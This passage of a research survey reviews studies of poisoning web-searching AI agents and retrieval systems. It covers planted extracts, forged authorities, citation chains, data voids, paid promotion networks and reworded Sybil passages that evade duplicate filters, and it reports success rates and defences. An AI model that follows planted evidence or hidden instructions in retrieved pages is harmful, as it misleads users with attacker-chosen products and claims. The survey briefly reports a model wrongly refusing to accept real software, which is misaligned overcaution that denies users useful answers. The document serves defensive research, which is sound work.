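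Measurements inside the models support this. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations in one subject area and tested them in another. In Qwen 32B, the classifiers separated valid from impossible statistics in isolated claims with an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for chance. In the four-source conversations, the score fell to 0.52. The classifiers might have missed a more complex signal, but these results suggest that the model doesn't check whether statistics are valid when it has several sources to combine.

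No instruction made any model discount only the impossible statistics. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered the index for impossible statistics by 0.39 in Opus, but it also lowered the index for valid statistics by 0.18, and it made Qwen rely more on both.

An attacker can easily invent a method and a set of statistics. In the most extreme case, when an open model called OLMo 3.1 estimated infections, one of the four sources gave impossible statistics and had 95% of the influence. The experiment used invented conversations with a fixed structure, so the exact shares may not carry over to retrieved documents. Still, a developer who counts sources could badly underestimate how much one of them can influence an answer.

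### Changes that no attacker caused

Some answers change even when the added text contains no claims. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, sampling 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without it. Average accuracy usually changed very little. On any benchmark, it changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

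Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the overall averages understate how much accuracy changed on individual questions. The researchers measured the average size of the change per question, whether a gain or a loss, and subtracted the amount that random sampling would produce. They also measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall, but the average change per question was 4.6 points and the average loss on the worst-affected tenth was 26.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

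Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Someone then adds meaningless text, and 40 right answers become wrong while 40 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but counting only the answers that went from right to wrong would suggest that an attack had fooled the model on 5% of the questions it could answer. Fasolino's fooled rate is this kind of count, but it was only 0.4% in runs with no altered passages, so very little of the other rates is due to chance.

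If an attacker rewrites passages but keeps their length about the same, running the original prompt twice is a reasonable control. If the attacker adds passages, the control should add harmless passages of similar length, because even ten made-up tokens caused measurable changes in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Longer text generally caused larger changes, although for GPT-5.5 the loss on the worst-affected questions stopped growing after about 100 tokens.

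Steering is easier than degrading to distinguish from the effect of meaningless text. Meaningless text may cause a wrong answer, but on an open question it will rarely produce the particular falsehood the attacker wanted. In the study by Zou and colleagues, texts that only repeated the question serve as a rough control for this. They succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 48% for a single false text. But on a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is also the attacker's answer, so a study that uses such questions needs the control even to measure steering.

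An attacker could in principle exploit the instability by finding questions on which meaningless text disrupts the model's answers, but this would be hard without access to the model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in accuracy on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so knowing which questions are vulnerable in one model is of almost no help in predicting which are vulnerable in another. A model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its accuracy would change, but not in which direction.

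Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the problem. When GPT-4.1 worked through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the average change per question fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Some questions were still badly affected even when GPT-5.4 reasoned at high effort. In an attack study without a suitable control, an effect of two or three points could therefore come entirely from the presence of extra text.

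## Web search and research agents: small shares of what is read

When researchers give a model a fixed set of passages, they choose what share of them is false. On the open web, that share depends on the search engine and the agent's queries. An attacker must first get the agent to read a page and then to use it. These two steps correspond to the two factors in Zhang and colleagues' formula, Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E].

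A real case gave them a reason to apply it to health advice. After a draft of their study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers took 460 questions from similar forums and simulated an attack that promoted a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent Co-STORM for 99 questions, and 46 of its reports mentioned the compound:

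Pr[M] = 99/460 × 46/99 = 21.5% × 46.5% = 10%.

The 10% average includes many people whose questions never retrieved the altered page. For those whose questions did, the chance was nearly one in two. A search engine that kept out half of the altered pages would halve the overall rate, as would a model that ignored half of them, but the better search engine would not lower the chance for people who still got the page.

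### The same few pages keep coming back

Research agents turn one question into many searches, but they can still retrieve the same page for different questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 176 questions in 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet subscription or finding a restaurant for brunch. Pages from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the addresses that three open agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. One YouTube page came up for eleven product comparisons.

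An attacker therefore has to guess only the topic, not the question. Weight-loss supplements were an exception, as almost no user-written page recurred, perhaps because health authorities dominate the results. The simulated attack never reached any of the agents on that topic.

The researchers added about 13 words to the search extract of the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often, then to the extracts of the top three such pages, then to those of every page from one community. They did this by intercepting the agents' searches, without posting anything online.

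| Agent and pages altered | Altered page retrieved | Mentioned once retrieved | Mentioned overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM, one page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM, three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM, whole community | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM, one page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM, three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM, whole community | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
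| OmniThink, one page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink, three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink, whole community | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Extra pages helped the attacker less than expected. If three pages each had an independent 60.6% chance of turning up, at least one would reach Co-STORM 94% of the time. The actual figure was 66.1%, probably because the second and third pages turn up less often and for many of the same questions. With OmniThink, altering a whole community did slightly worse than altering one page, because the altered pages were retrieved more often but used much less.

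With one page altered, the attacker's thirteen words made up a median of 0.1% of the words Co-STORM received in a run, 0.6% for STORM and 3.1% for OmniThink. Co-STORM was still the easiest to steer, by a small margin. It copies every extract it retrieves into its working notes, whereas OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of its report.

Plausibility also seems to matter. When the altered page was retrieved, a fictitious roadside-assistance company appeared in two thirds of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's. A fictitious cryptocurrency appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's reports and none of STORM's.

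Some agents read whole pages instead of extracts. To imitate them, the researchers appended about 130 words to each of three complete Reddit threads, so that the added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. When an altered thread reached the agent, Co-STORM mentioned the attacker's product 52.5% of the time, STORM 40.6% and OmniThink 29.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with those for a single altered extract and conclude that the surrounding text diluted the attack only modestly. Three altered extracts are a fairer comparison, and the rates were 9 to 12 points lower than with those, even though the added text was ten times as long. Honest text on the same page protects the answer, but much less than the attacker's small share of the text would suggest.

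All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a stronger model might do better. But the researchers always put the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where users write the content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, which left Co-STORM with 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automated grader's average score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers think the true loss is larger, because the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and because blocking removes accounts of real experiences along with planted text. That seems likely for questions about brunch, but their numbers don't demonstrate it. Blocking these sites also doesn't stop an attacker from planting text on others.

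A model could also inspect each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Inspecting only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and inspecting everything would increase it by 33% to 61%. Statistical filters that look for unnatural wording need less computation, but the planted text was more fluent than real Reddit comments, so such a filter would discard genuine comments first. Checking the finished report for anything unusual didn't work either, because a report with a planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

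The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research because those systems search from their companies' own servers, and a test would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web. The systems' citations give some indirect evidence. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). OpenAI's system therefore looks much less exposed to this particular attack, although it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

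### Instructions, authority and agreement

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the second factor almost on its own. Its test, SearchGEO, ensures that the agent's first search returns the attacker's pages. The test is named after generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of getting web pages into AI answers. It has 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacked. An attack succeeded only if the answer recommended the attacker's invented product or service, so a mention was not enough.

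| What the attacker supplied | Results replaced, out of ten | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claims | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search extract that doesn't match its page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three agreeing pages | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A chain of pages that cite each other | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

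Injected instructions almost never worked, although a single planted email had usually been enough against GPT-4o in the test by Chang and colleagues. The two tests differ in many ways, but newer models seem much better at refusing instructions in web pages. They are much worse at rejecting false evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 2.3% to 18.2% when the same hidden text was worded as a factual claim instead of an instruction.

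The citation chain consisted of an invented authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. It did at least as well as three agreeing pages on 11 of the 13 models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Across all models combined, the chain succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but only 18.2% of finance cases.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Overall success was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models came out between late 2025 and May 2026, so these figures may not hold for their successors.

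False pages can still affect a model that scores 0.0%. In 8 of its 264 attacked cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Across all the models, the same happened in 15% of the citation-chain attacks that counted as failures. The researchers also didn't adapt the false pages to the models that resisted them, as a real attacker might.

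### Distinct sources, repetition and rank

The attacks that replaced three results succeeded more often than those that replaced one, but they also differed in content. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of pages within each attack, using only Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the agreeing set succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. The citation chain's success rate rose similarly. Repeating the forged authority two or three times made almost no difference.

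The attack succeeded more often with three pages by apparently different authors than with three copies of one page, even though one attacker had written them all. Both sets made up 30% of the results, so the higher success rate came from the number of sources that looked distinct, not the attacker's share of the results.

Rank within the ten results mattered little. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. Each figure comes from about 44 cases, so a 13-point difference could easily be chance, though the rise from 39% to 77% is unlikely to be. Rank still matters a great deal for an attacker on the live web, because a page that ranks too low never reaches the model.

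### Rejecting the real thing

A model can resist false recommendations by distrusting everything unfamiliar, including things that exist. Chen and colleagues tested for this with ten questions about skills, which are add-ons for a real open-source agent program called OpenClaw. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate in eight of the ten cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

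The results reversed when three agreeing pages promoted an invented skill. Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten and supplied the command to install it. In a second test covering three agent programs, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. Claude's wrongful rejections seem specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in 11 clean cases about other software, but that sample is small.

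GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main test was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour here. Chen and colleagues note that it searched only 1.4 times per case on average, compared with 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and suggest that GPT models rely more on their training data. That would explain both results, because a model trained on text about established password managers can ignore an invented one, but its training data probably contained little about add-ons for a new program.

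Telling the agent to examine its sources and check claims against each other helped only partly. It cut the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard software lowered the rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it slightly for Gemini. With a forged authority, Gemini's rate rose by 31.8 points. A safeguard tested on one model may therefore not work on another.

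### Questions almost nobody has written about

A data void is a search term for which little or no content exists. An attacker who publishes one page about it may control only one of ten search results but supply all of the relevant evidence. In the terms used earlier, the number of useful honest passages is zero, so no other evidence competes with the false page.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and published one page for each. When they questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, the attacker's page appeared in 31% of the responses, nearly always as a citation. The figure was 42.3% for pages on websites that search engines could find more easily. Sceptical questions lowered the rate only slightly. These percentages include answers that cited the page with a warning, but only 26.8% of the responses that used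 or cited the page contained a warning.

In the best-known example, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a joke ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal website in February 2026. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, until Germain added a sentence saying that it wasn't satire.

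In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain describes how Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming that she had won a later contest. The chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He attributes this to his BBC article and several blog posts, which had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, one page was enough when no one else had written about the subject, but one more was not enough once others had. This is only an anecdote, and the search engine may have ranked her article lower.

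Choosing a subject that nobody else has written about doesn't guarantee an attacker success. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search services often cite. Eight of ten services cited the posts within seven days. But Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that posts on other topics mostly weren't cited.

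The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five paired comparisons, an article on a site that a service already favoured appeared sooner than articles elsewhere. On less favoured sites, the most successful attempt needed 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog was still uncited after a week and 40 posts. Germain's personal site did far better than that blog, perhaps because search engines had already indexed it. The number of pages is often a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because pages that the search doesn't retrieve add nothing to the context.

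### When the attacker publishes several pages

In March 2026 a Chinese television programme about consumer rights invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind of campaign in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They invented 154 brands of products such as sunscreen and power banks and wrote five pages for each. These 770 false pages made up about 1% of a collection that also held 72,039 real ones.

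They kept the number of pages and the false claim fixed and varied how the pages presented the claim. The simplest version only asserted it. The most elaborate spread apparent support, such as test reports, certificates and customer ratings, over several kinds of page. Ten agents answered 120 questions in each condition. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured an invented brand, counting only runs in which the brand reached the agent.

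| Agent | Bare claim | Apparent support | Bare claim, cautious prompt | Apparent support, cautious prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

Each figure appears to rest on only about 60 runs, so small differences mean little. The rates are still far above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.0% in SearchGEO. The models and questions differed, and Bi and colleagues also counted weak endorsements, such as calling a brand worth considering. The contrast is a good reason not to treat a low score on one test as typical of a company's models.

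Every brand had five pages, so the test can't show how many pages an attacker needs. But changing what the pages said affected the results. With the cautious prompt, the ten agents together endorsed an invented brand in 28.6% of exposed runs when the pages made a bare claim and in 38.6% when they offered apparent support. The agents found new independent evidence in about 17% of runs in both cases, so the pages with apparent support did not succeed by discouraging checks.

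The cautious prompt raised that rate of checking from about 2%, but it added 1.8 searches or page visits per question and 24.5% more tokens on average. With this prompt, all ten agents gave somewhat less useful answers. Letting the model reason before acting also cut the rate of endorsement, by 9 to 20 points in the two models where the researchers tested it.

### A real publishing network

Paid campaigns of this kind already operate on a large scale. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI search service cited one of them within an hour.

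In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from two articles they ordered from a vendor. They followed the names of the vendor's apparent clients from account to account and found 3,755 linked accounts on three Chinese content platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts in detail and identified 466,357 articles from them as probable paid promotion. The typical account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles evidently depend on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

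The researchers then asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories where the network's clients compete. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited, or 7.2% including copies on other websites. Pages that named the client made up 20%, but some of these were genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share of pages written by the network's accounts, at 18%, largely because it often cites a publishing platform that Baidu owns.

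The share could be much higher for a single question than the 4.5% average. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, two of its three answers called one client the "king" of the market, a phrase the network had promoted heavily. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles.

In a larger set of questions about 14 clients, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. These figures don't measure the network's success, because some clients are well known for other reasons and the assistants might have named them without any paid articles. The correlation between how many articles a client had and how often it appeared was slightly negative and not statistically significant, though 14 clients are too few to rule out a real relationship.

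In a smaller set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it, and in 15% of the others. This is the closest the data come to showing an effect, but a popular brand would attract both more pages and more recommendations, which would produce the same pattern without any influence from the network. Tang and colleagues state clearly that their data show association, not effect. Measuring the effect would require removing the network's pages from the search results and asking the same questions again. Zhang and colleagues had that kind of control over retrieval only with open agents.

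## Copies, repetition and sources that only look independent

Limiting each item's influence does not stop an attacker who can supply many items. Suppose four unconnected websites each have one page that names Everest as the highest mountain, and an attacker has six pages that name Mount Fuji. Fuji wins six to four if each page gets one vote, but Everest wins four to one if each source gets one vote.

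| What gets a vote | Everest | Mount Fuji |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each page | 4 | 6 |
| Each source | 4 | 1 |
| Each apparent source, after the attacker publishes under six names | 4 | 6 |
| Each source, if the four Everest pages all copied one encyclopedia | 1 | 1 |

The limit on influence, B, is one vote in every row, and only the number of votes changes. In the third row, the attacker has created Sybil sources, which look like many separate sources but which one party secretly runs. In the fourth row, the honest pages also look more independent than they are. Giving each source one vote therefore works only if someone knows which pages belong together. A model that reads all ten pages in one prompt has no explicit rule for grouping them, so its response to copies depends on its training.

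### Repetition against credibility

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between conflicting sources. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities.

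Overall, the 13 models favoured government agencies most and newspapers second, followed by people and social media users. Eleven of them favoured both agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The agencies didn't exist, so the models were responding to official-sounding names, which an attacker can also make up.

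Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a social media version that they strengthened in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it |
|---|---:|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

When the social media version appeared in two tables, every model favoured it, whether or not a second user had vouched for it. When it appeared in one table that named both users, the models still favoured the government version. Repeating the text therefore mattered far more than adding a second user. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

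Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. If f is the original model, g the model in training, U a prompt without repetition and R the same prompt with a repeated table, training minimizes

0.2 · D(f(U) ‖ g(U)) + 0.8 · D(f(U) ‖ g(R)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second removes the effect of the copy.

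Schuster and colleagues trained the model with newspapers and private people as sources and tested it with government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a social media table appeared twice against a government one, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. For a repeated table with no source, it fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. But all the copies were exact, so the result doesn't show that the training would work on reworded copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in this test.

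### Why repetition did not help against a search agent

These results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that repeating one forged authority made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, while adding apparently separate sources greatly increased the attack's success. Differences in design could explain this. In the table experiment, adding one copy changed the balance from one against one to two against one. In the search experiment, three copies still shared the list with seven genuine results. The search agent could also recommend any product, and an attack counted only if the agent recommended the attacker's, so the experiment did not record smaller shifts in probability. The sample was also so small that a change of 15 points could be due to chance.

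Other experiments suggest that the form of the question matters. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, asked yes-or-no questions with two excerpts on one side and one on the other. They then repeated the lone excerpt until it filled four of six places. Across six open models, this raised the share of decisions favoring its side by 9 to 52 percentage points. Replacing three of the four copies with different documents added only another 0.4 to 16 points in the four models with the fullest results. Copies also moved the answers by 16 to 21 points when three models wrote out a reply, so the effect doesn't depend on reading the model's internal probabilities.

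Copies were much less effective at steering answers to open questions. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B received ten passages: six from the attacker, two supporting the right answer and two filler. When the attacker's six were nearly identical, the model gave the attacker's answer to only 4.0% of 500 questions. The copies still degraded its answers. It answered 16.4% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 38.2% and gave some other wrong answer to 41.4%.

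Copies hardly matter if no source disagrees. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four small models up to five documents about fictional events, all of which supported the right answer. Exact copies changed accuracy by less than four points. Five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised it by 11 to 24 points over one document. One clear document may have been enough to produce this gain, without corroboration. Gemma-3-12B answered 82.4% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia article alone and 80.1% from all five kinds of document, though the two sets of questions only overlapped.

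Copies thus seem to work as a tiebreaker when a model must choose between two stated answers, but to have much less influence when it can answer freely. Differences in experimental design probably explain most of the disagreement, but none of these experiments tested the same passages in both formats, and they also used different models. Developers can remove a means of attack by deleting exact copies, which, judging by the results of Ross and colleagues, barely reduces accuracy.

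Rewording makes repetition harder to recognize. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Distinct documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. When answers changed, it took an average of about 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. The models did not see the documents' web addresses, so they could judge whether the sources were separate only from the text.

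Asking a model which document it relied on is not a good check either. On only 26% of questions in another of Naphade's tests, Llama-3.1-70B identified the document whose removal would change its answer the most.

### Grouping records by origin

Training and prompting both rely on the model to discount copies. The record-grouping method of Liu and colleagues does this before the model reads anything. A separate process sorts the retrieved records into groups that share an origin. Software then deletes exact copies within each group and merges the remaining passages. If one of the attacker's pages gives a height for Mount Fuji and another describes a survey, the merged record keeps both details. Each group makes a single contribution of limited size.

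Whether two sources are independent depends on the claim. If two articles report a measurement from the same laboratory but contain separate interviews, they count as one source for the measurement and two for claims based on the interviews.

In symbols, if P is the grouping, the combined evidence is

E(P) = Σ a(content of G), summed over every group G in P,

where a turns a group's content into a contribution no larger than B. An exact copy doesn't change a group's content, so it doesn't change E. New text from the same origin can change only that group's contribution, by at most 2B, no matter how many pages carry it.

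To test the effect of wrong grouping, the researchers gave four open models the same 160 words of evidence in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. They measured influence as the probability of the answer the evidence supports, relative to the one alternative.

- Splitting one document into four records added 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points of influence.
- Merging four separate sources into one record removed 9.13 to 31.79 points.

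Extra records also bring extra headers and labels. When both versions had six slots, with identical headers and total length, the effects shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. All 16 were still in the expected direction, though four of the intervals included zero. These smaller figures isolate the effect of dividing the text, but the larger ones are closer to what an attacker would gain in practice, because each extra page usually comes with its own header.

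### How much a grouping error can matter

Let P be the correct grouping and Q the one that the software uses. The method's error bound is

‖E(P) − E(Q)‖ ≤ B · Δ(P, Q),

where Δ counts the groups in either grouping that have no match in the other, comparing groups by their content. The answer is safe if its margin is larger than L · B · Δ, where L is the most that the margin can change per unit change in E.

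In the mountain example, B and L are both 1 and Everest leads by three votes. Suppose the attacker's six pages all have different wording, and the software mistakes one of them for a separate source. The correct group of six has no match in Q, and the wrong groups of five and one have no match in P, so Δ is 3. The bound then allows a change of three votes, which could erase the lead, so it can't guarantee that Everest wins. In an ordinary vote the lead would fall only to two. The bound is looser because it covers every rule with the same B, including rules in which a group's contribution reverses when its content changes. If the software treats all six pages as separate, Δ is 7 and Fuji wins the ordinary vote.

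This guarantee applies to the sum E, which a language model doesn't calculate when it reads the grouped records in one prompt. The model's behaviour can be erratic. In another experiment, with 48 pairs of fictional products, Liu and colleagues compared putting text in one record with splitting it across four, again in matched slots. When all the text restated a single marketing brief, splitting it helped the promoted product in three models, by 9.7 to 27.4 points, but hurt it by 4.4 points in Mistral-7B. When the text came from four independent sources, giving each its own record raised their influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. Grouping determines what the model receives, but limiting each group's effect on the answer requires a combining rule outside the model.

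### Two worlds with the same text

Grouping records also requires a way to find out where they come from. Suppose two newspapers report that 12,000 vehicles a day cross a bridge. Each paper may have sent someone to count them, or both may have copied a press release. The articles could be identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the text must group them the same way in both and will be wrong in one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a rule can always recover origins from text if and only if no two possible cases have the same text but different origins.

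Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calculates what this uncertainty costs. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds, and two reports that are each right with probability p both say yes. If the second report is a copy, the probability that the claim is true is p. If the reports are independent, it is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.7, these are 70% and 84.5%. A rule that can't tell the cases apart must be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them, and it keeps the error that low only by answering about 77% in both. A more capable model can't remove this error, because the text doesn't show which case applies.

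Similar wording can still be useful evidence of a common origin, but it is less useful when the writers want to hide that origin.

### More agents without more evidence

Even when no author is dishonest, a program that coordinates several AI agents may send them all the same document and then treat their reports as separate evidence. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the earlier reports contain, even if a different agent wrote it in different words.

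To measure the effect, Bara had a small language model estimate fictional companies' total revenue from memos. The memos gave some figures only as percentages or growth rates, so the model had to do arithmetic. Each memo also differed from the company's true revenue by a random error that rereading could not remove. A statistical formula then treated every report as independent and combined them into one estimate with a 95% range.

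The range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports narrowed the range without making the estimate much more accurate. Bara also kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of separate memos they reported on. The range contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16.

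Reports on the same memo are not entirely worthless, since each reading may correct mistakes in another. If every pair of reports has a correlation of ρ, then m reports carry as much information as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. The model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo, and Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81. By this formula, 32 reports were worth only about 1.2. Allowing one contribution per memo would have been close to correct.

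A formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo, but treated their reading errors as independent, did much better than the naive one. Its range still contained the truth as little as 85.0% of the time. Allowing for shared mistakes raised this to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, though the correction's settings came from a separate set of 100 companies. Recording where reports came from therefore helps, but combining them also requires an estimate of how strongly reports with the same origin depend on each other.

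### Software that looks for similar text

In the same study, Bara tested whether software could use similar wording to tell which reports came from the same source. Each of 200 cases had four reports, based on either one memo or four different ones. Bara replaced the explanations in the reports with prepared text, written in either similar or different styles, and left the estimates unchanged. Software then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

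Changing the style altered the average number of groups by 1.43. Changing the true number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. No similarity threshold worked. Every threshold either split at least 85% of the pairs of reports that shared a memo or merged at least 85% of the pairs that didn't. The test was deliberately hard, because the prepared explanations contained nothing specific to the memo.

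Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar tool. It compares the meanings of texts through vectors, as a retriever does, and correctly grouped all 96 sets of records based on a single marketing brief. Methods that compare words directly got none right. But the records all restated the same three facts from fixed templates, so their shared meaning was unusually easy to detect.

Lee and Kim's benchmark is a more realistic test because it uses passages of about 100 words that a language model wrote to support the same false answer in different words. A filter that flags passages with at least 60% of their words in common caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups. A stricter word filter might have caught some of the reworded groups. The table shows how a filter based on meaning performed at three thresholds.

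| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Legitimate pairs wrongly flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting looks quite usable until attackers start writing passages to evade it. Its false alarms are pairs of ordinary passages on the same topic, which a retriever is supposed to find. Ten passages make 45 pairs, so an error rate of 1.8% per pair could still affect many questions.

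Rewording also made the attack more effective. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 22.8% of the time with six reworded passages, compared with 4.0% with six copies of one passage. Lee and Kim attribute this to the appearance of independent support. Another possible explanation is that six versions give the attacker six chances to write a convincing passage instead of one.

On the full set of 2,982 questions, five models gave the attacker's answer 16.1–22.2% of the time when they received six reworded attacker passages. Their accuracy fell from 30.6–46.7% without an attack to 12.3–18.9%. The benchmark always used six attacker passages against two good ones, so it can't show how much effect each additional attacker passage has.

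### What a limit per source needs

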